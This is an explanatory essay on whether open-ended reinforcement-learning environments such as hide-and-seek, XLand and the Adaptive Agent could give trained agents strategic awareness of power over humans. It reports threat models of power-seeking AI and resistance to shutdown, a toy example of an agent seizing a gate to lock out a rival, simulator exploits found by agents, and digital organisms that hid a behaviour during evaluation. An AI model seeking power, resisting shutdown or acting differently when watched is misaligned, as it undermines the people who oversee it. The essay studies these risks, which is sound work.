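# Open-ended environments and autocurricula as a route to strategic awareness in reinforcement learners

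## Strategic awareness and the training of agents in simulated worlds

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a game or a simulation, and training makes the actions that earned a high score more likely next time. In most research the environment sets one fixed task, but some researchers build environments that keep producing new ones. The new tasks can come from agents that compete and keep defeating one another's strategies, from a program that generates millions of new games, or from a neural network that generates the world as the agent moves through it. Could an agent that starts with no knowledge of people come to understand power over them by training in a rich enough world of this kind?

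*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the worry that capable agents with faulty objectives would seek power over humans, since power helps with nearly any objective. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. An agent can pursue power as part of a plan only if it has some idea of what power does. Carlsmith mentions one possible source of that understanding, which he credits to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Developers might train planning agents among many other agents, or by something like evolution, until the agents had a broad picture of how the world works, and then fine-tune them for particular jobs.

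### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. A system has advanced capability if it beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models capture fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. By power he means, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. Alexander Turner and colleagues supplied a formal measure of this idea, called POWER.

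To meet this definition, a system must use its models when it plans, not just have the knowledge. Writing a good essay on coups would not be enough to qualify a text predictor. Carlsmith does not require the system to store what it knows in a particular way, as long as it comes close enough to having such a model that the difference would not change anyone's predictions of its behaviour. He also treats strategic awareness as a matter of degree. His rough benchmark is a system that could work out, about as well as a human could, what would follow if it had more computing power or tried to stop people switching it off.

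AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves, but Carlsmith denies it strategic awareness because it models only the board. AlphaStar is a harder case. It plays StarCraft, a video game in which each side builds an economy and an army, and it carries out complicated strategies over long stretches of play. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar represents the long-term consequences of its actions at all.

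### How reinforcement learning works

In a small invented world, two agents move around a grid of squares. An orchard at one end yields one berry every two steps, and the only way in is through a gate that a lever opens and shuts.

At each step an agent receives an observation, here the contents of the 25 squares around it, and chooses an action. It can move in one of four directions or, if it is next to the lever, pull the lever. It then receives a numerical reward, 1 for a berry and 0 otherwise. The environment is everything outside the agent, including the other agent and the rule that awards the point. The policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) compares this process to operant conditioning in psychology, where rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent.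 An episode is one run of the world from start to reset.

Training pushes the policy towards a high total reward over the episode. Most algorithms count late rewards for less than early ones, a practice called discounting. The quantity they try to raise is then

$$G = \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

where each r is the reward at one step, T is the number of steps in the episode, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

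How heavily an agent discounts future reward can decide whether it learns to take control of anything. Suppose that with the gate open, the two agents share the orchard and each gets a berry every four steps. One of them could instead spend its first twenty steps walking to the lever and shutting the other out. It would eat nothing on the way, but afterwards it would get a berry every two steps. Shutting the other agent out scores higher only if the agent discounts lightly enough for the later berries to outweigh the ones it misses at the start.

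| Episode and discount | Share the orchard | Seize the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps, no discount | 50 | 90 |
| 200 steps, γ = 0.99 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| 200 steps, γ = 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 30 steps, no discount | 7 | 5 |

An agent that works to gain control over its environment gives up reward now for more reward later. In a short episode, or under a steep discount, the later reward never makes up for the early loss, so training steers the agent away from seeking control, however good its learning algorithm is. Designers choose the episode length and discount rate, often to save computation.

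The agent also cannot see the whole grid, a condition called partial observability. If its rival is out of view, the agent cannot tell from its current observation whether the rival is heading for the lever. A policy that reacts only to the current observation will do badly here, but one with some memory can do better because it can keep track of where the rival was last seen. Any world with other agents in it is partially observable to some degree, because an agent can never directly see what another is about to do.

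In self-play, designers train an agent against current or past copies of itself, which serve as the second agent. Early copies in the orchard world wander about and shut the gate by accident. Once one version has learned to shut it on purpose, later versions face opponents that lock them out, and reaching the lever first becomes a new task. After that, the task may be to block the path to the lever or to slip through before the gate closes. The agents, rather than the designers, create these tasks for one another by changing their behaviour, and researchers call such a sequence an autocurriculum.

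An autocurriculum can stop producing new things to learn. With only one lever and a few dozen squares in the orchard, the agents would soon learn all they could, and further training would only refine their existing behaviour. Informally, a process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and that a learner can still learn from. Open-ended training takes place inside such a process and generally needs many more worlds, goals and co-players (the other agents acting in the same task) than the orchard offers.

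### Competing for power, understanding it and wanting it

An agent that reliably shuts its rival out of the orchard has gained a little power over that rival, but it may not understand anything about power. Its policy may be only a habit of going to the lever and pulling it. As long as the world stays the same, the agent will collect as many berries with this habit as it would if it understood what the gate does.

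A planning agent would use the lever for a different reason. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses an agent called PlaNet as an example. PlaNet has learned three models. One estimates the current state of the world from past observations and actions, one predicts the next state from the present state and an action, and one predicts the reward in a given state. At every step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and refines the sequences accordingly. In the orchard, such an agent would shut the gate because it predicted more berries with the gate shut. If the rival gained a second way in, and the learned models were good enough to cover the change, the agent would no longer predict more berries from shutting the gate and would stop using the lever, whereas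 an agent acting from habit would keep using it.

A policy without an explicit planner might still do something like planning within its weights. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far existing policies do this. They point out that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which plans explicitly, learned a range of concepts that human chess players use, including king safety. This gives some support to the idea that training on a game can produce real representations of what matters in the game, though it is not yet evidence about representations of the world outside the game.

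Skilled competition is weak evidence of strategic awareness. Carlsmith warns against assuming that an AI system must need an ability for a task because humans do. He thinks such claims have a poor record, and StarCraft is one of his examples. It was unclear whether AlphaStar needed high-level planning to play well, though one might have expected it to.

An agent can also understand power without wanting it. If the reward is changed so that an agent loses points whenever its rival goes hungry, an agent with an excellent model of the gate will leave it open. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes any desire for domination from strategic competence, which it treats as the ability to anticipate how others will respond, allocate resources and revise plans when the first attempt fails. Mathematical results show that the best possible policies in some decision problems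 tend to keep options open or gather power, but, as the paper notes, they do not establish that a trained system will follow the best possible policy. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on an AI valuing power for its own sake either. He sets those cases aside and concentrates on agents that would find power useful for something else.

Situational awareness is the concept closest to strategic awareness and the easiest to confuse with it. It is a model's ability to apply what it knows about itself and its circumstances. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes it as a model knowing that it is an AI system, that people may be evaluating it, and that its outputs affect its later training. The paper stresses that this knowledge has to be first-person. General facts about how developers test language models count only if a model can use them when it is itself being tested. Ngo and colleagues found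 that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as model architecture and training, whereas earlier tests on other models had been inconclusive.

The two kinds of awareness overlap, since Ngo and colleagues count knowledge of how humans will respond to the model's behaviour as part of situational awareness, and answering Carlsmith's question about being switched off requires both. But an agent could have one without the other. It might know exactly what it is but not understand well what it could do with control of a company's servers, or it might model human politics well without knowing that it is a program. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise lists situational awareness and power-seeking as separate properties, and treats resistance to shutdown as a special case of power-seeking.

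Behaviour that looks aware can involve little understanding. Ngo and colleagues cite an old experiment in which digital organisms, small self-copying programs, evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. An evolved response to a cue is enough to explain this change in behaviour.

### Learners with and without human data

How plausible this route to strategic awareness looks depends heavily on what the agent has learned before it enters the simulated world. An agent trained from scratch learns only from its own experience, without human text, video or demonstrations, while a pretrained agent starts from a model already trained on large amounts of human data.

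The content of human data matters as much as its presence. MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) recounts that AlphaGo learned by studying human games, whereas AlphaZero taught itself. AlphaGo therefore fails the test for a from-scratch learner, but the game records were about stones on a board and gave it no more information about people than AlphaZero had.

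Internet text, by contrast, is full of elections, takeovers, strikes and wars. Carlsmith judged training on it to be a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. A pretrained agent therefore has much of the relevant knowledge before it enters any simulated world. It is uncertain whether the agent uses that knowledge when it plans, and practice in simulated worlds might lead it to do so even if it learned no new facts about humans there.

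A learner trained from scratch can learn about people only through its environment. Carlsmith notes that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless to the humans who supplied it. A simulator's bugs and the pattern of its tasks are evidence about whoever built it, though only a very capable learner could infer much from them.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work at DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. CNA's *UK-based AI startup Ineffable raises $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed financing* reports that the company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge through its own experience, without relying on human-generated data. By September, according to Kahn, it had hired three of Silver's former colleagues from AlphaStar. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David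 Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver considers large language models limited because they are built on human knowledge, and that in April 2025 he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called for agents that learn from their own experience over months or years.

Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, whose premise conflicts with training agents purely in simulation. He and his co-founder Khurram Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. The page for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises this view. If they are right, an agent that learned only in simulation would have large gaps in its picture of the world. An agent that kept learning in the real world could fill some of them, but it would also meet actual people there,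 so it would be much less puzzling where it learned about power.

### The four links

Four conditions must hold for a learner trained from scratch to reach strategic awareness through simulated worlds alone, and any one of them can fail even if the other three are met.

1. Challenges keep coming. The world has to go on posing tasks that are new to the agent and still within its reach. The orchard would fail here early.
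2. Some of the challenges turn on power. A generator could produce new mazes for ever without producing one in which it matters who controls what. The orchard does better on this count, since one agent can decide whether another eats.
3. The agent represents power instead of only reacting to it. It needs a model of what control would bring, and it has to plan with that model. Running to the lever out of habit does not count, however often it wins.
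4. The representation applies to real humans. A co-player that is a copy of the agent, and that can do nothing except walk and pull a lever, is a long way from a person who can telephone a colleague, change a law or cut the electricity.

A pretrained agent does not need the whole chain. Human text can supply examples of how power is used and a good deal of knowledge about the people involved. This makes the second and fourth links easier to achieve, so most of the remaining difficulty is in the third.

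## How competition between agents creates new tasks: hide-and-seek

A lone agent in a fixed world eventually has nothing left to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a one-player version of Go. The player puts black stones on an empty 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner that has found it can't improve with more practice. Adding a second player, who places white stones, turns this into ordinary Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

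Researchers have to keep building new environments for a lone agent to continue learning. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem" and suggest letting agents set problems for one another instead. Their paper introduced the term autocurriculum.

Each time one of the orchard agents changes its strategy, the other has to find a counter-strategy and then learn to carry it out move by move. Ordinary reward-seeking is enough to make it explore, because its old behaviour no longer earns reward.

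Leibo and colleagues count groups as well as individuals as learners, and they distinguish exogenous challenges, which come from outside a learner, from endogenous ones, which come from within it. A rival player or a competing group poses an exogenous challenge. An endogenous challenge arises when members of a group compete or fail to coordinate. For example, people who share a pasture each gain by grazing more animals, but together they ruin it. They can agree on a limit, but then someone has to enforce it, and everyone would prefer that somebody else do it. If they hire guards to enforce the limit, someone then has to supervise the guards.

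### The game and its rules

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea with a team game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated playground with boxes and ramps, where the walls and rooms changed between episodes. Agents could move, turn, and grab objects to drag them or lock them in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

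Reward depended almost entirely on sight. At each step the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' view and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost points for straying too far outside the play area, but they received no reward for touching a box or a ramp. Each episode lasted 240 steps. During the preparation phase, which took up the first 40%, the seekers could not move and no agent earned any reward.

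A hider can spend the whole preparation phase dragging boxes without losing any points, whereas the orchard agent had to accept an early loss to gain control.

The agents learned by self-play with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the policy. They shared one policy, which had no explicit planner. Each agent acted on its own observations and memory, and saw only the objects in front of it and in its line of sight.

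### Six stages of strategy

Over hundreds of millions of episodes, the two teams went through six stages.

| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early on |
| Fort building | Hiders drag boxes into place and lock them to make a shelter | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp against the shelter and climb over the wall | About 100 million |
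| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps into their shelter or lock them out of reach | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before the seekers can use them | Later still |

Once the seekers could chase well, they usually spotted a hider in the open, so hiders did better if they built a barrier. A finished fort made chasing useless and gave the seekers their first reason to use ramps. The hiders then had to both build the fort and deal with the ramps before the preparation phase ended. These problems are exogenous challenges in Leibo and colleagues' sense. The hiders also faced an endogenous challenge, because they had little time and had to divide up the work, but they shared a single reward and so had no reason to compete with one another.

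Box surfing depended on a quirk of the simulator. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator let them do this even when they were not standing on the ground. A seeker could therefore use a locked ramp to get on top of a box, hold on to it and ride it to the wall of the fort by pushing itself along. This would not work with a real box. In the last two of the six stages, seekers learned to exploit this quirk and hiders then learned to defend against it. According to OpenAI's post on the experiment, the researchers had not known that the environment supported some of the strategies the agents found.

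*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, describes other exploits from the same project. In early versions the playground had no boundary, and hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers stopped this by enclosing the space and adding the penalty for leaving it. Later, hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it passed through the wall and out of the game. Taking away a tool that an opponent needs is useful far beyond hide-and-seek, but the hiders' method works only in a faulty simulator.

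### The scale and variety it took

In Baker and colleagues' measurements, agents with the standard network of 1.6 million parameters reached ramp defence in 34 hours, after 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps of play. The figure is somewhat higher than the one in the table because it comes from a separate set of measurements.

Batch size, the amount of experience that goes into each update of the policy, strongly affected how far the agents progressed. The standard batch held 64,000 short chunks of play. According to OpenAI's post, batch size made little difference to the number of episodes the agents needed at 32,000 and above, though training finished much sooner with larger batches. At 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached ramp defence in the episodes allotted. This is probably because a new trick seldom works at first, so its few successes in a small batch are hard to distinguish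 from noise.

When Baker and colleagues randomised less of the environment, fewer of the six stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes settled for a cruder tactic, running away with a box as a movable shield. A long autocurriculum therefore needs an environment that varies enough for simple tactics to eventually fail, as well as an opponent that keeps improving.

### What the agents could do to one another

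The hiders gained considerable control over the seekers. They could block the seekers' view and path, and they could lock a ramp the seekers needed, which kept them from using it for the rest of the episode. An appendix to the paper describes hiders that physically trapped seekers. The seekers had less control over the hiders, though they could chase them, keep them in sight and break into their forts.

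No agent could injure another, send a message, make a threat, bargain or change the rules. When an episode ended, each team lost any advantage it had built up. Opponents always came from the same training and had the same body and the same few actions. Hide-and-seek therefore partly meets the second condition for strategic awareness, that some of the challenges depend on power, but the only power in it is control over space and objects.

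As in the orchard, behaviour alone does not show whether the hiders understood what a ramp would let a seeker do or had only formed a habit of locking ramps. If the agents had learned something general about objects, barriers and opponents, it should help them with other tasks, and Baker and colleagues tested whether it did.

### Curiosity as an alternative, and the transfer tests

Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with rewarding an agent for curiosity, which can also get it to learn without being set a task. In the main version they tried, the agent counts its visits to each state and earns more for reaching rare ones. If a state consists only of the positions of the boxes, the agent earns its reward by moving boxes to new places. They also tried a version in which a state included everything a hide-and-seek agent observes.

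Agents trained on curiosity moved objects around with no apparent purpose, and they did less with the objects when the state contained more detail. Baker and colleagues concluded that competition would be the better way to produce skills that humans recognise as useful, particularly as environments grow. They judged this by eye, however, which favours hide-and-seek because people know what a fort is for. To compare the methods quantitatively, they ran transfer tests in which they trained three groups of agents on five new tasks: agents pretrained on hide-and-seek, agents pretrained on curiosity and agents with no previous training.

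| Test | Task | Result of pretraining on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes move off in two directions and report how many went one way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order that the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
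| Blueprint construction | Move boxes onto marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around an object | Same final score as no pretraining, but slower to learn |

In the shelter construction test, agents pretrained on hide-and-seek learned to build a shelter around an object more slowly than agents that had never built anything, even though they had spent millions of episodes building shelters. Baker and colleagues think the skills were entangled in the network, so further training could not easily separate a skill from its original context and reuse it. They suspect that pretraining helped in three of the tests because the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the world, which is easier than reusing a skill. In its post, OpenAI predicts that agents would form more general skills in more diverse environments, where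 they would have to use each skill in many contexts.

All five tests used the same simulator and similar objects, and the agents trained further on each one. Strategic knowledge would have to transfer across much larger differences than these to apply to real people.

Researchers have reused hide-and-seek several times, for instance as a test game in DeepMind's XLand. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version with one hider and one seeker, both built on a pretrained model and so starting with human knowledge. The agents saw the world through generated images, acted by writing short Python programs, and after every round of five games wrote notes for the agents in the next round. Hiders built a shelter by round 4, after at most 20 games, and seekers crossed a wall with a ramp by round 10, after at most 50. In 2019, these behaviours took about 25 million and 100 million episodes.

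*AgentGarten* warns against using these numbers to compare learning speed directly. Its agents already knew about walls, ramps and hiding, and mostly had to learn how to apply that knowledge in this world. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment. Competition helps agents like these practise strategies that people have already written about more than it helps them discover new ones.

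### How self-play can go round in circles

Even when agents keep changing their strategies, they may not be getting anywhere. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play rests on an assumption, namely that an agent which beats its latest predecessor will also beat all the earlier ones. This holds in what game theorists call a transitive game, where if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In the simplest case each agent v has a rating f(v), and its result against an opponent w is the difference between their ratings:

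$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

Any change that raises an agent's rating then helps it against everyone. Chess ratings use a related formula, in which the gap in ratings determines the probability of winning:

$$P(v \text{ beats } w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (f(v) - f(w))}}$$

where α is a positive constant that sets how much a given gap matters. Self-play suits games of this kind because it keeps the players evenly matched. The formula implies that a small improvement in rating changes an agent's chance of winning by an amount proportional to P(1−P). At a 99% chance of winning, that amount is about a twenty-fifth of what it is at 50%, so an agent that nearly always wins gets very little signal about how to improve.

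*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses rock-paper-scissors as an example of a non-transitive game. Suppose the first agent always plays rock, and each new agent trains only against the latest one. The second agent learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock. Each agent beats the one before it, yet the fourth is identical to the first and loses to the second. Leibo and colleagues note that in a richer game the agents might carry out the same strategies differently each time around, which could make the cycle hard to notice.

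Hide-and-seek could also cycle between old strategies if the agents forgot what they had learned. Suppose the seekers stopped using ramps because the hiders always locked them. Hiders that trained only against these seekers would have no reason to keep locking ramps, and once they stopped, ramps would work for the seekers again.

The usual remedy is to keep a population of earlier agents and train against a mixture of them. One method that Balduzzi and colleagues studied trains each new agent against a Nash equilibrium of the population, a mixture that no member can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the next agent learns paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of those two is all paper, and the next agent learns scissors. Once the population contains all three, the equilibrium is one third of each. Every reply to that mixture scores zero on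 average, so an agent gains nothing by going back to rock.

Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide limited forces among several battlefields, and on a similar game. Training against the equilibrium mixture greatly outperformed ordinary self-play, and training against an equal mixture of all earlier agents worked about as well. A method that encouraged agents to specialise in what they were good at did better still.

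The number of past opponents a learner needs depends on the game. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares the strategies in games such as Go and StarCraft to a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents the number of cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) among strategies of that strength. A wider top requires a larger population for training to settle. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) tested this relationship on data from real chess and found that it did not hold exactly, because the smallest population that worked did not always match the size of the largest group of strategies that form cycles.

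Forgetting a strategy does no harm if a better one has replaced it. Leibo and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences that human Go players use, then dropped some in favour of new variations.

Training against a population of old opponents prevents wasteful relearning, but it cannot create new strategies once agents have found all those the game allows. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has only three strategies to find. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy space of their hide-and-seek environment is "inherently bounded" and think agents are unlikely to get past the six stages unless someone extends the environment.

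## Training across millions of generated games: XLand and the Adaptive Agent

The hide-and-seek agents ran out of new strategies because they had only one game to play. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) used a program to generate games in an environment they called XLand. Their agents learned from scratch and could then play many games they had not seen in training. This result prompted new forecasts about AI.

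### Worlds, goals and co-players

An XLand task has three parts: a world, a goal for each player, and the policies of the co-players.

The world is everything physical at the start of an episode, including a walled 3D terrain of tiles and ramps, movable objects in four shapes and three colours, and the players' starting positions. Even a terrain of nine by nine tiles can take more than 10^16 forms. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other, the tagging gadget, removes an object or a player from the world for three seconds, then returns it to its starting position.

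Co-players are part of the task because they change what the agent has to do. For example, an agent might earn reward for holding either a purple or a yellow sphere. If a co-player takes the purple one, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player tags everyone it sees, the agent may have to stay out of sight or tag it first.

The program builds goals from simple conditions that are either true or false, such as being near an object, holding it, seeing a player, or an object being on a particular floor. It joins conditions with "and" to make an option, and it can join several options with "or". The reward at each step is

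$$r_g(s) = \max_{i=1}^{k} \left[ \min_{j=1}^{n_i} \phi_{ij}(s) \right]$$

where φ with subscripts i and j is 1 if condition j of option i holds in state s, and 0 if it does not. The minimum is 1 only when every condition in an option holds, and the maximum is 1 when at least one option is complete.

In one example from the paper, the agent can earn a point in two ways. Option A is to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere. Option B is to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it.

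| Situation | Option A | Option B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stands by the yellow sphere, empty-handed, and sees the opponent | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1, 1) = 1 | 1 |
| The opponent picks up the yellow sphere and stays close | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 | 0 |
| The agent picks up a purple sphere | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 | 1 |
| The opponent carries the yellow sphere away, still in view | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(0, 1, 0) = 0 | 0 |

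An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so an agent can earn at most 900 points. In this game, control of the yellow sphere largely determines whether the agent earns anything, much as control of the gate did in the orchard.

Players see their own goals but not their co-players'. The 2021 agents also did not observe their reward, so they had to judge from what they saw whether they had achieved their goal.

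Hide-and-seek takes only one condition per player in this language. The language can also express a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each of three coloured spheres loses to one of the others. Goals of three options and three conditions each, drawn from about 200 possible conditions, give more than 10^37 different two-player games. Stooke and colleagues prove that a small edit to a goal can change a game's competitiveness only by a limited amount, so an agent can move from easy games to hard ones in small steps.

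### The training loop

Most games drawn at random from such a large space are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn from. The training program therefore tested each proposed task before using it, a procedure called dynamic task generation. It ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that acted at random, and it accepted the task only if all of the following were true:

- The agent seldom scored high.
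- The agent reliably did better than the control policy.
- The control policy scored low.

The paper gives example thresholds for rejecting a task: random play averages 5 points or more, or the agent scores over 450 in any of its ten runs. As the agent improved, tasks it had mastered dropped out and harder ones qualified. In the later generations, the accepted games became more competitive and had stronger opponents, though the program was not designed to select for either.

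The best thresholds for this filter change during training, so DeepMind trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and periodically compared them. If one agent was clearly better than another, the program replaced the weaker one with a copy of the stronger and slightly changed the copy's settings. This method is called population-based training.

The researchers needed to compare agents across very different games, where 50 points may be excellent in one and poor in another. They divided an agent's score on each game by the score of the best mixture of agents they had so far, a Nash equilibrium like those in the previous section. They then sorted these normalised scores from worst to best and took the percentiles from 0 to 50. A 10th percentile of 80%, for example, means that the agent reaches at least 80% of the reference score on nine games out of ten. One agent counts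 as better than another only if it does at least as well at every percentile and strictly better at one. This measure rewards breadth, since an agent that excels at 40% of games and scores zero in the rest gets zero at every percentile from 0 to 50.

Training ran for five generations. The best agent of each generation became a teacher for the next, whose agents learned partly by imitating it (distillation). The teacher also joined the pool of co-players.

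The first two generations of agents trained with an alternating reward called self reward-play. They earned a point for achieving the goal, then another for undoing it, then another for achieving it again. The ordinary reward discourages an agent from touching anything, because moving things around may spoil a state that is already earning points. With self reward-play, the agent earns more by learning how to change things.

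In DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. At 900 steps per two-minute episode, those steps amount to roughly 845 years of play.

### Results on held-out games

The main test consisted of 1,678 held-out combinations of world and game, each played with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The final agent earned at least one point on 95% of them. Its score on each task was expressed as a percentage of a reference score, which came from agents the team had trained earlier in the project, some of them on simpler versions of XLand. The final agent's median was 112% and its 10th percentile 82%, up from 79% and 23% after the second generation. It therefore beat the reference on more than half of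 the tasks, but these scores do not show how close it came to the best possible play.

Apart from one task with a bug, the tasks on which the agent never scored required it to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. Stooke and colleagues judge these tasks impossible even for a human, since the co-player has no reason to cooperate. When they exclude these tasks, the agent scores on all the rest. Excluding them is a fair way to measure general competence in XLand, but it removes the tasks in which the agent's reward depended on getting another agent to do something.

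The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide-and-seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, and kept them out of training. In hide-and-seek, the final agent fled from the seeker and kept a ramp between them. As the seeker, it followed the hider closely and rarely lost sight of it. These games were partly familiar to the agent because it had trained on games in which its goal was to see the other player while that player pursued some other goal. The agent's success shows that it could recombine skills from related games without more training.

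Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed parts of the method. In the early generations, agents trained with the full method scored on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, but agents trained without self reward-play and dynamic task generation learned nothing useful. In a later test on the 10th percentile, removing population-based training lowered performance by about 20%, and also replacing a part of the network designed to handle goals with several options lowered it by about another 30%. Removing only dynamic task generation lowered it by about 65%. The agents therefore needed a way to find games that suited them, because a huge supply of games alone was not enough to keep them learning.

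Fine-tuning gave the strongest evidence of transfer. The researchers trained the final agent for another 100 million steps, about 30 minutes, on each of several hand-written tasks, and trained new agents for just as long. As a share of the 900-point maximum, the average scores were:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| New agent after 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent with no further training | 39% |
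| XLand agent after another 100 million steps | 77% |

The benefit was much larger than that of pretraining on hide-and-seek, as OpenAI's prediction about more diverse environments would suggest. However, the XLand agent had already trained for 2,000 times as long as the new agents, and the tasks used the same simulator, controls and objects as its training.

### How the agents behaved in unfamiliar situations

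In one hand-written puzzle, an agent had to place a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. The solution is a line with purple in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them several times. After about 50 seconds it found the right arrangement and stopped. It could not see its reward, so it must have had some way of recognising the goal state. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent experiments like this as a general fallback when it does not know what to do.

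In another task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor without a ramp, though the training worlds had always included one. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and climbed up. It is hard to tell whether the agent was trying to build a ramp or made one by luck and then used it. DeepMind acknowledges this, saying that such behaviours often seem accidental but occur consistently.

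Stooke and colleagues tested what the agent's network represents about its situation by grouping the network's internal activity into clusters and checking which facts they could read from them with at least 80% accuracy. They could tell how early it was in the episode, whether the agent was holding something and whether it had achieved its goal. They could not read the full set of conditions in the goal, which included conditions for options the agent was not pursuing. They conclude that the agent's understanding of the world is good but focused on what its current option requires. As with AlphaZero, training on games produced real representations, but it did little to make the agent represent anything that did not affect its reward.

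To study how agents treated one another, the researchers saved 13 versions of the final agent during training and paired every version with every other in 1,000 worlds. One game was a form of Chicken, in which each player can either cooperate or try to dominate the other. Later versions cooperated more with copies of themselves but tended to dominate very early versions. The researchers reasoned that cooperation only works if both sides are capable of it.

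The later versions' choices thus depended on the other player's skill. This is a small step towards strategic behaviour, but it requires little understanding. A skilled player moves differently from one that wanders about, and an agent could learn to respond to that difference without modelling why the other player behaves as it does.

Such a model would have helped in a task called Make Follow. The co-player's policy was to stay near the agent, and the agent earned points when the co-player stood on a certain floor, so the agent only had to walk there. It never managed this without further training. The researchers attribute the failure to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others want and will do. Because co-players' goals are hidden, the agent needed to experiment with the co-player's behaviour. It did not, though it readily experimented with cubes. After 30 minutes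 of fine-tuning on an easier version, it reliably led the co-player to the right floor. Agents can evidently learn to steer another player when that earns reward, though fine-tuning on one task may teach only the habit of walking to that floor.

The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps or bridge a chasm to reach an object. It fell into the chasm and could not get out. No training world had contained a place without an exit, and the researchers suggest that the agents assumed they could not get trapped. An agent that had never experienced permanent loss would have similar trouble understanding what it means to lose power for good.

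### Learning within an episode: the Adaptive Agent

The 2021 agents could attempt a new game immediately, but to get much better at it they needed further training, which changes the network's weights. People often improve at a game after a few tries. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) built directly on XLand to produce an agent that could do the same, the Adaptive Agent (AdA).

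Their version, XLand 2.0, adds rules about what happens when objects meet. Under one rule, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube replaces both with a purple cube and a new black cube. The program can hide some or all of a rule, so the agent has to discover it by experiment. Some rules are traps that destroy objects the agent needs. These additions bring the number of possible tasks to at least 10^40.

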